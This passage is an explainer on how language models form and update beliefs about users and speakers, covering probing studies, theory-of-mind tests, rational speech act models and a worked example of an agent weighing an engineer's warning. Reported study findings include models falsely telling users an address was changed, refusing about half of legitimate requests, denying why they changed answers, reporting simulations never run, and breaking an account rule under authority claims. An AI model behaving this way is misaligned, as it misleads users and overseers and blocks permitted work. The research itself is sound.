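The researchers also had the user ask the models direct questions, such as how much she cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5. A separate program then worked out which flight those answers implied. Its recommendations were generally better than the models' own, so some of the models' error came from turning beliefs into choices. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B could name a character's mental state but not predict what the character would do.

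### Why good recommendations aren't enough

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the internals of the same models, mainly the Gemma ones. As mentioned earlier, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses (the Bayes-trained model) agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices (the choice-trained model) agreed 69% of the time. These figures are higher than the accuracies in the table because they measure agreement with the assistant, which is sometimes wrong about the user.

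Tsvilodub and colleagues first tested whether the order of the evidence affected the models' behaviour. Order shouldn't matter to a Bayesian, because multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same posterior. It often does matter to language models, and *Everything Is Prediction* describes how their predictions can change when the examples in a prompt are reordered. But when the team shuffled the first four rounds, neither fine-tuned model did noticeably worse.

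When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the assistant, it still favoured the assistant's second choice over its last, giving them average probabilities of 52% and 17%. The choice-trained model gave them 48% and 26%. Both models were overconfident. The Bayes-trained model gave its top choice of flight an average probability of 74%, while the assistant gave its own top choice 46%.

All this is still compatible with different beliefs, because a recommendation depends only on the average of what an assistant believes:

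$$EU(o) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,(o \cdot \theta) = o \cdot \bar{\theta}$$

Here $o$ is the list of a flight's features, $\theta$ is a possible set of weights and $\bar{\theta}$ is the average set of weights under the assistant's beliefs. An assistant that is certain the user's weight on price is −0.5 will recommend the same flight as one that assigns equal probability to −1 and 0. They differ only in how they respond to new evidence. If the user now makes a choice that only someone indifferent to price would make, the uncertain assistant will move to 0, while the certain one will stay at −0.5.

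### Reading a belief out of the network

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum predicts a quantity of interest, such as the Bayesian Assistant's probability that the user strongly prefers cheap flights. They then test the probe on conversations they didn't use to fit it.

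Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted probes to each layer and measured how far the decoded probabilities were from the assistant's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This score is 0 when the decoded probabilities $q$ equal the assistant's probabilities $p$, and it grows as they move apart. Spreading the probability evenly over the five possible weights would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Before about layer 15, the probes did no better than that. Between layers 15 and 25, the score fell to 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the choice-trained one. For the original model, it stayed close to the score for an even spread.

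Fine-tuning put information about the user's preferences into the middle layers in a form that a probe can extract with a simple formula, but the model may not use it. The user's choices are all in the conversation, so the hidden states may contain traces of them, and a probe might combine those traces into a belief that the model never forms. Using a simple formula makes this less likely. So does the comparison with the original model, which was given the same conversations, because the probes recovered much less from its hidden states.

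A probe that finds nothing isn't conclusive either, because the model might store the belief in a way that no weighted sum can recover. A probe also tests only for what researchers fitted it to find. If a model represents the user as "a business traveller" and has no separate belief about price, a probe for price may faintly pick up the business-traveller representation, which researchers might mistake for a vague belief about price.

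### Changing the belief

The way to find out whether a model uses a belief is to change it. Tsvilodub and colleagues took the 500 training conversations in which the assistant was most convinced that the user liked, say, long flights, and averaged the model's hidden states over them. They then mixed this average $v$ into the hidden states $h$ of a new conversation:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha v$$

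With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the result is half old and half new. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change in conversations where the same edit would change the assistant's decision, and stay the same in the others. The researchers averaged the success rates for these two groups. A model unaffected by the edits would score 0.5.

The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77. Adding random numbers of the same size had hardly any effect, so merely disturbing the network doesn't explain the result. The choice-trained model scored 0.52, so its recommendations barely depended on the edited belief, even though a probe could read a reasonable version of it. In the upper layers of the Bayes-trained model, too, the probe could still read the belief, but editing it no longer made a difference.

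The researchers also gave each model the other's beliefs. The choice-trained model improved from 0.52 to 0.61, and the Bayes-trained model dropped from 0.77 to 0.61. If the models had differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the choice-trained model should have reached 0.77, so it seems to be worse at using beliefs as well.

Comparing each model's recommendations with the best flights a program calculated from its decoded beliefs also supports this. For the Bayes-trained model, the program agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time and the model itself agreed 84% of the time. For the choice-trained model, the figures were 78% and 69%. The choice-trained model therefore contained useful information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

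The evidence that beliefs cause choices is still partial. With a score of 0.77, many recommendations didn't follow the edit, usually because the model kept its original answer. The edit also had to cover eight layers and 33 pieces of text to work well. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1 8B and almost absent in Qwen-2.5 7B, although fine-tuning had improved Qwen's recommendations too and a probe could read its beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues seem to have tuned the edit on Gemma, so it may have missed the place where Qwen turns beliefs into recommendations. Qwen may also reach its recommendations in some other way.

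An exploratory experiment bears on whether a model keeps a belief at all. An assistant can reach the same posterior either by updating after each round and carrying the result forward, or by looking back over all the rounds when it needs an answer. The researchers blocked connections inside the Bayes-trained model so that it could do only one of these at a time. Its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 68% when it could only look back, and to 56% when it could only carry a result forward, so the model apparently relies more on rereading. If larger models work this way, an agent might lose what it learned from the engineer's first message once that message drops out of the text it can see.

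### Beliefs as well as preferences

The user in the flight task can see every flight's price and duration, so she is never mistaken about them, and only her preferences are hidden. Muchovej and colleagues tested a model with characters who, like the engineer, can be mistaken. They asked whether the model's answers could all come from a single account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

In the first scenario, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what Jason liked, what he believed was in each container and what was really there, and asked it to predict which one he would open. They compared its predictions for all 243 combinations with those of several simple models. Its predictions best matched those of the model that accounted for Jason's beliefs, his desires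 and the effort of walking.

The test is rather easy because "box" is the right answer 85% of the time. Jason should walk across the room to the basket only if he thinks it holds something he likes and the box doesn't. GPT-4o correctly answered "basket" in some cases, so it wasn't just naming the nearest container.

The second scenario has the same structure, with waiting in place of walking. The character is at a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each could be action, romance or both. If GPT-4o had been using one general account of minds, its answers about the fruit should have predicted its answers about the films. But the correlation between its predictions of actions in the two scenarios was only 0.48. When the researchers gave it the action and asked for the mental state, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

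Some of this gap may be reasonable. Waiting an hour and a half is a bigger sacrifice than walking across a room, so it is stronger evidence of how much someone wants something, and even a perfectly consistent observer might draw different conclusions about desires in the two cases. The remaining test avoids this problem because it stays within one scenario. The researchers took the mental states that GPT-4o had inferred from an action and checked whether it would predict the same action from them, and often it didn't. An observer who says that Jason walked to the basket because he likes oranges, but then predicts that an orange-lover with the same beliefs would open the box, isn't using the same theory to explain actions as to predict them.

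These results come from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested that November. An earlier workshop paper on the work, *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025), had a title about language models in general. The 2026 version's title mentions only GPT-4o, which fits the evidence better. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, but they tested only one, and it came out before models that reason at length before answering were common.

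### Newer models, and evidence in words

Reasoning of that kind greatly improves how well a model can apply Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models made-up protein classes, a prior, and exact probabilities for the results of each experiment. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal program's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal program. Models still failed when the likelihoods were too complicated for a formula, and sometimes reported results of simulations they hadn't run. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved those problems once it could write and run code.

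So the poor results on the flight task probably understate what a current model can do with enough time to think. But the protein task supplies every likelihood in the prompt, whereas an agent that reads the engineer's warning has to come up with its own speaker model. If that model is bad, the agent can reach the wrong conclusion even if it multiplies perfectly.

Filbry and colleagues also found that models' beliefs changed between chats. They asked for probabilities of related events and checked whether a bookmaker could offer bets that the model would accept but be certain to lose. For example, someone who gives one candidate a 60% chance of winning and her only rival 50% would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns 1 whoever wins. Across separate chats, more than half of the answers had this kind of flaw for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemma 4 31B's answers had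 it in only one of 30 cases. Filbry and colleagues recommend that an AI system keep a written record of its beliefs between conversations.

There is much less evidence on how models update on what people tell them. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o written evidence about science questions and asked how confident it was in its answers. Its average confidence was 93% with no evidence, and it rose to 99% with true evidence and fell to 88% with conflicting evidence, as it should have. But irrelevant passages, which shouldn't have changed its confidence, lowered it to 86%. The test also didn't require GPT-4o to work out anything about the person making the statements.

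Systems that do track a user through what she says often keep the belief outside the language model. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built one for health counselling, where "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks" could come from someone who is worried about side effects or someone who is thinking of stopping. After each message, it chooses the belief $q$ about the user's state $s$ that minimises

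$$D(q(s) \parallel \tilde{p}(s)) - E_q[\log p(o \mid s)]$$

where $\tilde{p}(s)$ is what it expected before the message and $o$ is the message. The first term penalises moving far from the prior, and the other rewards states that make the message likely. If $q$ can take any shape, the best choice is exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. Luo and colleagues report better estimates of users' states than other systems based on language models. This shows that an engineer can add such a belief to a system, which is a different matter from whether the language model had one already.

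A middle option is to make the model write its belief down. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training a model to copy a Bayesian program that recommends films. The model first writes its estimate of the user's eight preference weights, then scores every film and recommends the one with the highest score. Anyone can read this belief without a probe, and a researcher can easily test it by changing one of the written weights and checking whether the scores change to match.

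### What behaviour alone can establish

Outsiders can fit probes only to models whose weights are public, which is one reason the evidence about internal beliefs comes from small models. For most commercial systems, they have to rely on the model's behavior.

A model whose recommendations don't improve over five rounds isn't basing them on a properly updated belief, and GPT-4o's conflicting answers about Jason can't all have come from one consistent theory. But poor performance doesn't show that a model lacks the belief. A program could read more about the user from the choice-trained Gemma model's hidden states than the model's recommendations reflected.

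Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may succeed without inferring what a person believes. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* reports that language models were better than people at changing human listeners' beliefs, and suggests that rhetorical skill can achieve this without explicit reasoning about the listener's mind. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by specifying each one and checking which fits a model's individual choices. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* does this for models that choose what to show a learner, testing whether their choices fit a teacher that infers what the learner is missing or one of several simpler rules.

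The comparison can distinguish between the alternatives only if they predict different choices somewhere in the test. An assistant that has learned what a customer wants and one that always recommends the cheapest flight will make the same recommendations as long as the customer is short of money. They will recommend different flights when she gets a job that pays for her tickets.

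## What a warning shows about the speaker's knowledge

In the flight task, a user's choices were good evidence of her preferences because the researchers had specified how any given user would choose. The engineer's words can be good evidence of what she knows too, but only if the agent has a speaker model, which gives the probability that she would type a given message, or nothing, in different circumstances.

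The agent wants to know whether the deletion would break billing, but it isn't sure what the engineer knows, so it averages over the possibilities. If $H$ is the claim that billing would break, $w$ is her message and $k$ is her state of knowledge, the probability of the message when the claim is true is

$$P(w \mid H) = \sum_k P(w \mid H, k)\, P(k)$$

The agent repeats the calculation for the case where billing would be fine, then divides the first result by the second to get the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule. The formula assumes that the engineer is as likely to be well informed about a dangerous deletion as about a safe one. If that's wrong, $P(k)$ has to depend on $H$.

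### Words as choices

One way to estimate these probabilities is to assume that people choose their words to be informative. The rational speech act framework makes this assumption and treats talking as a choice, much as the maze program treats walking. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) applies the framework to a speaker who looks at three apples and says, "Some of the apples are red." Listeners usually conclude that at least one isn't red, although the sentence would be true if all three were.

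The model starts with a literal listener, who rules out whatever a sentence contradicts and treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely. If all three apples are red, "all" would leave him certain of the truth. "Some" would leave him choosing between one, two and three red apples, so he would give the truth a probability of one third. A speaker who can see every apple picks her words according to these probabilities:

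$$P(w \mid s) \propto P_{\text{lit}}(s \mid w)^{\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the true number of red apples, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the maze. With $\alpha$ at 1, she says "all" three times as often as "some" when all three apples are red. When only one or two are red, she always says "some", because "all" is false. After hearing "some", a listener who knows this and started with equal probabilities will give "all three are red" a probability of one ninth.

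Now suppose she can see only two of the apples, and both are red. She can't vouch for the third, so she would say "some" whatever its colour, and the listener learns nothing about it. To cover such cases, Goodman and Stuhlmüller have the speaker average over everything she still considers possible:

$$P(w \mid o, a) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\, E_{P(s \mid o, a)}\left[\ln P_{\text{lit}}(s \mid w)\right]\right)$$

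where $o$ is what she saw and $a$ is how much she was able to see.

In one scenario of an experiment with 50 people, Laura has received three letters of a kind that almost always contain cheques. She says on the phone how many letters she has looked at and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants then bet $100, divided among the possible numbers of cheques. They bet much less on three cheques than on two if Laura had looked at all three letters, but not if she had looked at only one or two.

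A second experiment used numbers. Suppose Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one has a cheque inside. She would have said "two" if both had contained cheques, so a total of three is unlikely, but the unopened letter could still bring the total to two. Participants bet little on three and didn't clearly prefer one to two. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, also had participants read sentences at their own pace and found that the speaker's likely knowledge immediately affected how they interpreted "some".

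Laura said how many letters she had looked at, but participants didn't entirely believe her. When she said she had looked at two, they still bet an average of about $35 that she knew the exact total. The main comparisons leave out the participants who doubted her. An agent usually isn't told what the speaker has seen and has to infer it from the same words it is trying to interpret.

*Modeling pragmatic inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, extends the model to do this. Its listener thinks each apple has an 80% chance of being red and that the speaker is equally likely to have seen none, one, two or all three of them. The speaker says only what she is sure of. Under these assumptions, she never says "some" if she has seen no apples. She says it 80% of the time if she has seen one, 96% if she has seen two, and about 65% if she has seen all three, because she can often say "all" instead.

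After hearing "some", the listener can be sure that she has seen at least one apple. The probability that she has seen all three rises only from 25% to 27%, and the probability that all three are red also barely changes. If she had said "all" or "none", he could have been certain that she had seen every apple, because she couldn't have been sure of either without seeing them all.

These predictions depend a lot on how the speaker handles her own uncertainty. In the chapter's earlier model, she imagines one possible state of the apples and describes it, so she can see two green apples, imagine that the third is red, and say "some". Schwarz, in *RSA models with partially informed speakers*, calls that model's predictions very implausible and offers a simpler model than the chapter's second one.

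### The engineer's warning in numbers

The same reasoning applies to the database. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the deletion would break billing, and a 30% chance that the engineer is an informed speaker, meaning that she has evidence about whether billing is at risk and her words depend on that evidence. Assume too that she isn't trying to mislead anyone.

The agent first sees a notification that shows only the start of her message, "Don't run that, it will break billing." An informed engineer would send a message that starts this way 90% of the time if the deletion were harmful. If it were safe, she would send one 2% of the time, perhaps because she had misread the command. An uninformed engineer would send one 10% of the time, whether the deletion was harmful or safe.

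The agent then opens the message, which also names a refund job that reads the old files on the last day of each month. Few people know about this job. An informed engineer would include such a detail 60% of the time if the deletion were harmful and 0.5% of the time if it were safe. An uninformed one would do so 0.2% of the time in either case.

| The engineer is | The deletion is | Prior | Chance of the vague warning | Posterior | Chance of the detailed warning | Posterior |
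|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Harmful | 1.5% | 90% | 15.1% | 60% | 76.1% |
| Informed | Safe | 28.5% | 2% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Uninformed | Harmful | 3.5% | 10% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Uninformed | Safe | 66.5% | 10% | 74.6% | 0.2% | 11.2% |

The posteriors come from multiplying and rescaling, as they did for the red and blue gems. Both sets use the same priors, because the detailed message includes the vague opening.

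After the vague warning, the probability of harm rises from 5% to 19%, but the probability that the engineer is informed falls from 30% to 22%. If the warning includes the detail, those probabilities are 77% and 88%. Whether a 19% chance of harm is enough reason for the agent to stop depends on how serious a billing failure would be.

The vague warning can be evidence both that a deletion is harmful and that the engineer who sent it is uninformed. Harmful deletions are rare, so an informed engineer seldom has anything to warn about. Averaged over harmful and safe deletions, she would send the warning 6.4% of the time, while an uninformed engineer would send it 10% of the time. But the sender may still be informed, and an informed engineer is 45 times as likely to send the warning about a harmful deletion as about a safe one, so the warning still makes harm more likely.

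The detail changes this because an uninformed engineer would rarely guess it. Averaged in the same way, an informed engineer would send the detailed warning about 3.5% of the time, 17 times as often as an uninformed one. A detail therefore helps more when it is harder to supply without being informed. If the agent's own command had contained the name of the refund job, an uninformed engineer could have copied it. If she would then have mentioned it 5% of the time, the probability of harm after the detailed warning would be only 24%, and the probability that the engineer was informed would be 23%.

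The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, use a simpler model that gives a useful rule. Their source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives a positive report with the same probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true. If $h$ is the prior probability of the claim, $r$ is the probability that the source is reliable, and the report is about the claim itself, then

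$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,(r + a(1-r))}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

A reliable source gives a positive report exactly when the claim is true, which has probability $h$. An unreliable source gives one with probability $a$, so a positive report makes the source look more reliable only if $h$ is greater than $a$. In the engineer's case, the probability of harm is 5%. A vague warning lowers her credibility because an unreliable source would give one with probability 10%, but a detailed warning raises it because that probability falls to 0.2%.

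The agent can revise its view of her again when it finds out whether she was right. If it has seen only the vague warning, learning that billing does read the old files raises the probability that she was informed from 22% to 79%, while learning that the files were unused lowers it to 8%. It should remember the outcome the next time she objects to something.

### Evidence from silence

The agent can also learn from what the engineer leaves out. Suppose it opens her message and finds nothing after "it will break billing". An informed engineer who saw a real danger would often have explained it, so the probability of harm falls from 19% to about 10%, and the probability that she is informed falls from 22% to 11%. If the agent has seen only the notification, it shouldn't make this adjustment, because the rest of the message may contain an explanation.

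If the engineer sees the command and doesn't object, the probability of harm falls from 5% to 3.6%. The warning changed it more, because the agent expected silence. The probability that she is informed rises very slightly, to 31%, since uninformed people object a little more often.

Silence is much stronger evidence when the person would have known and spoken up. If the agent is sure that the engineer is informed, her silence cuts the probability of harm to about 0.5%, but if it is sure that she knows nothing about billing, her silence changes nothing. The agent also has to consider whether she saw the command. If she is informed but there is only a 50% chance that she was at her desk, the probability of harm after an hour of silence is still 2.8%.

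The meaning of silence depends on what else the speaker could have said. In the textbook model of the apples, a speaker who has seen all three can always say something true, because "all", "some" and "none" cover every case. A speaker who has seen only two apples, both green, can't be sure that any of these sentences is true, so *Modeling pragmatic inference* gives her the option of saying nothing. Her silence shows that she hasn't seen all three apples. In the database case, though, even informed people are quiet most of the time, because most deletions are safe.

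### Ten people and one rumour

A second engineer sends the same vague warning. If she reached her opinion independently and the agent knows equally little about her, her warning multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.5, as the first one did, and the probability rises to 51%. A third independent warning raises it to 82%. After ten such warnings, the odds of harm are more than 100,000 to 1.

The agent can multiply like this only if, given the truth about the deletion, one person's report doesn't make another's more or less likely, a condition that Bovens and Hartmann state explicitly. Reports from ten people who all heard the same rumour in the office chat don't meet this condition. If the first person's warning started the rumour and the other nine people would have passed it on whether or not it was true, the other nine messages have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of harm stays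 at 19%.

Real cases can fall between these extremes. People may check rumours before repeating them, or at least drop the sillier ones. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of passing on a true warning and an 80% chance of passing on a false one, together they would multiply the odds of harm by a further factor of 2.9, and the probability of harm would be about 40%. So the agent should find out where each person got the information before counting their warnings.

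Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report from the same instrument sometimes supports a claim more strongly than one from a new, independent instrument. With $h$ at 5%, $r$ at 30% and $a$ at 10%, two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the claim to 70%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 60%. A randomizer would probably have given a negative report the second time, so a second positive report is a good sign that the instrument works.

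That result depends on the randomizer making a fresh guess each time. An engineer who has guessed that the deletion is dangerous doesn't guess again when the agent asks whether she is sure. She would almost certainly give the same answer whether or not she was informed, so her second answer gives the agent almost no further evidence of what she knows.

When a source may be unreliable, a second claim that supports the same conclusion can make that conclusion less likely. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance that the company's move to new storage was left unfinished. If it was, billing and search each have a 30% chance of still using the old files, and if not, each has a 10% chance. An engineer has a 30% chance of being reliable, and otherwise claims a problem 80% of the time, whether or not there is one. When she says that billing uses the old files, the probability of an unfinished move rises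 to 52.4%. When she adds that search does too, it falls to 51.3%. The second claim fits an unfinished move, but it also makes her more likely to be unreliable, which weakens both claims as evidence.

An unusual claim is much more credible when independent witnesses agree on it. The chapter *Testimony* (2003), in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses why a less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible one. Suppose two engineers separately name the job that will fail, and each has a 30% chance of knowing and otherwise picks a job at random. If there are only two possible jobs and the engineers agree, there is a 78% chance that they are right. With 200 possible jobs, that chance rises to 97%, even though the job they named had only a 0.5% chance of being the right one beforehand. This is because two people who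 were guessing would hardly ever choose the same job out of 200.

### Storing the claim and the speaker

An agent can't use a warning to infer what the speaker knows if it records "the deletion will break billing" without recording who said it. Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale, because they learn from text that mixes measurements, opinions, mistakes and lies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the research organisation LawZero, has proposed a different way to train AI systems, which he calls Scientist AI.

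*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data as two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a person or organisation said something, with the source, place and time. Most text would be recorded as communication acts. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true, although the claim is false.

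Bengio and colleagues would train a system called the Predictor to estimate how probable statements are, given all these records. Its possible explanations for someone's claim must include the claim being true. They can also include the speaker's beliefs and motives, which the Predictor can only infer. A user could then ask how likely it is that the Earth accelerates upwards, and separately how likely the Flat Earth Society is to say so. An ordinary language model learns to predict the text, so its training doesn't separate these two probabilities.

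This is also meant to stop a system from believing a claim just because it has read that claim many times. In his summary of an interview with Bengio from April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains that if many people say the Earth is flat, the best explanation may be that they share a false belief. The Predictor would still have to discover that their statements have a common origin. The labels include the names and dates it would need, but people who post rumours rarely say where they heard them.

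Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. Recording a false claim as a factual observation could be a serious mistake, because the Predictor would then treat the claim as certain, and contrary evidence couldn't lower its probability. The opposite mistake, recording a correct measurement as only someone's claim, is less serious because the Predictor can still work out that the measurement is probably true.

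A more basic difficulty is that most text outside mathematics and formal science consists of people's claims, so the Predictor would see few direct facts about topics such as office politics. Bengio and colleagues expect what it learns about truth in well-measured areas to carry over to these topics, partly because a single fact can explain what many different people say. They present this as an assumption that needs testing.

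Existing AI agents can use part of this idea. For example, an agent could note that an engineer typed a warning at 2:02 p.m., before anyone had told her about the move to new files. If the agent reads its notes the next week, it can see that the warning was out of date.

### Whether models can tell a correction from a mistake

Basta and colleagues reported two experiments on vigilance in an October 2026 preprint. Vigilance means weighing a message by its content and by the competence and motives of its source. In the first experiment, mentioned earlier, simulated users disputed the answers of seven models. The questions covered law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. For each model, the researchers kept up to 150 questions that it consistently got right and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong.

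The users' wording was the same whether they were right or wrong, and they never gave an argument. Some simply disagreed, sometimes after saying who they were. Others claimed expertise, repeated themselves or named a textbook, which was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

Counting how often a model gives in can't show whether it is vigilant, since a model that never gives in would resist every mistake and also reject every correction. Basta and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It assumes that the model has some level of conviction that the user is right, and gives in when this exceeds a threshold. Let $R$ be the share of conversations in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and $W$ the share in which it gives in to one who is wrong. Then

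$$d' = z(R) - z(W), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R) + z(W)\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the model separates right users from wrong ones. Bias, $c$, measures how reluctant it is to give in to anyone. A model that gives in to 84% of right users and 50% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 1 and a $c$ of −0.5. If it gives in to 50% and 16% instead, $c$ rises to 0.5 but $d'$ is still 1, because the model gives in less often but is no better at telling who is right.

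These are the results for plain disagreement, including the versions with a stated identity, and for citations:

| Model | Gives in to wrong users: plain / citation | Gives in to right users: plain / citation | $d'$: plain / citation | $c$: plain / citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 14% | 40% / 70% | 1.63 / 1.58 | 1.08 / 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 14% | 46% / 67% | 1.64 / 1.50 | 0.92 / 0.32 |
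| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 78% | 83% / 86% | 0.89 / 0.32 | −0.51 / −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 81% | 84% / 91% | 0.85 / 0.44 | −0.56 / −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 74% | 90% / 86% | 0.62 / 0.43 | −0.95 / −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 97% | 79% / 93% | 0.68 / −0.45 | −0.47 / −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 96% | 99% / 98% | Too close to 100% to estimate | Too close to 100% to estimate |

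The GPT-6 models were the only ones with a $d'$ above 1 under any kind of pressure from the user. They also rejected many valid corrections, especially when the user gave no reason. Llama accepted almost every correction, valid or not. When a user just asked it to double-check, it changed a correct answer only 4% of the time, so it was responding to the objection rather than reconsidering its answer.

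Five of the seven models gave in more readily when a user cited a textbook than when a user simply disagreed without stating an identity. Citations also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. None of the models could look the textbook up, but giving some weight to a citation could still be sensible, because people who name a source may be right more often than people who don't. That would explain only the change in bias, meaning how readily the models gave in. Their reduced sensitivity to whether the user was right is harder to justify, particularly because the real textbooks were well known and a model might have recognised them.

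Stronger wording had much less effect. Claiming to be a leading authority worked no better than saying "I work in this field", except on Ministral 14B, which gave in somewhat more often as the wording got stronger. The GPT-6 models gave in less often to the strongest statements. When pressure built up over several messages, models were nearly always most likely to give in at the first one.

The researchers also asked the models why they had changed their answers. Most said the user's message had led them to reconsider. Ministral 8B denied this in about 30% of the cases where it had abandoned a correct answer. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so this result is less certain than the others.

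### Telling a model to rely on evidence

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to change its mind only for good reasons. Basta and colleagues tried this on three of the models, telling them to recheck an answer when someone insisted or claimed expertise, but to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported the change.

This mostly made models less likely to accept corrections, whether right or wrong. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna accepted less than 1% of wrong corrections, down from 7%, but also only 32% of valid ones, down from 61%. Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 11% for wrong corrections and from 99% to 38% for valid ones. Ministral 3B hardly changed.

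Sensitivity clearly improved only in Llama's response to citations. Llama gave in to wrong users 70% of the time instead of 96%, and still accepted about 97% of valid corrections. It also did better than when it was simply warned not to just agree with the user.

The test put the instruction at a disadvantage, though. The instruction told models to ask for a reason when the user hadn't given one, but the simulated users never answered questions or offered arguments. A model could therefore find out who was right only by solving the problem again, and half the problems were ones it had consistently got wrong. A real engineer could answer the model's question by naming the refund job.

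### When a model has to act

In the second experiment, the same models worked as customer-support agents for an invented company. A user wanted to change the email address on an account. The rules allowed this only if a system message reported that the user had entered a valid code. The user pressured the agent by claiming authority, saying that others agreed, citing a source or repeating the request.

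Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without a valid code in 960 conversations each. They also handled at least 98% of the legitimate requests. Llama never broke the rule even though it had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first experiment.

Ministral 3B did break the rule in 58 of the 672 conversations kept for analysis, and 45 of those 58 followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule but refused about half of the legitimate requests. In another 20% of legitimate requests, it told the user that it had changed the address when it hadn't.

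Basta and colleagues conclude that giving in on answers doesn't predict breaking rules, at least for the stronger models. The second task also requires less judgment about the user, because the system message determines what the model should do and the model can ignore everything else the user says. All 30 scenarios used the same template, so the result may not extend to rules that are harder to apply. But it does suggest that the database agent's job would be easier if it could run the billing software on a copy of the database without the old files. It could then see whether anything breaks without judging who objected or how much they knew.

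## What the speaker's motives do to the evidence

The calculation for the engineer's warning assumed that she wasn't trying to mislead the agent, however much or little she knew about billing. But people who object often want something, and what they want affects how likely they are to give a false warning.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates vigilance towards a speaker's motives from vigilance towards her competence, a distinction from work on epistemic vigilance by Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010). The name of the refund job was a good test of competence, but a dishonest person can make up a job, so it is a poor test of motives.

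### A speaker who would say it either way

Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance that the engineer is a manipulator. A manipulator wants to delay the deletion for reasons of her own, and half the time she would invent a detail like the refund job, whether or not billing is at risk. The probabilities of the other two types fall in proportion, from 30% and 70% to 27% and 63%. Everything else stays the same, including the 5% prior for harm.

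| The engineer is | The deletion is | Prior | Chance of the detailed warning | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Harmful | 1.35% | 60% | 13.4% |
| Informed | Safe | 25.65% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Uninformed | Harmful | 3.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Uninformed | Safe | 59.85% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| A manipulator | Harmful | 0.5% | 50% | 4.1% |
| A manipulator | Safe | 9.5% | 50% | 78.3% |

If one person in ten is a manipulator, the same message that raised the probability of harm to 77% raises it only to 18%, and there is an 82% chance that a manipulator wrote it. A manipulator's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, because she is as likely to send it about a safe deletion as about a harmful one. Sincere people rarely have such a detail to report, so the one manipulator sends almost five times as many detailed warnings as the other nine people combined. Even a 1% chance that the engineer is a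 manipulator would lower the probability of harm from 77% to 55%.

The agent can recover most of the lost evidence by checking the detail. Suppose it can see the list of scheduled jobs but not which files each job reads. Suppose also that an informed engineer always names a real job, while a made-up or guessed job has a 2% chance of matching one on the list. If the agent finds the refund job on the list, the probability of harm rises to 78%, and the probability that the engineer is a manipulator falls to 10%.

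If the job isn't on the list, the probability of harm returns to its starting value of 5%. The agent has learned a lot about her by catching the lie, but the lie isn't evidence about the files, because a manipulator would have lied about a dangerous deletion too. The probability therefore doesn't fall below 5%.

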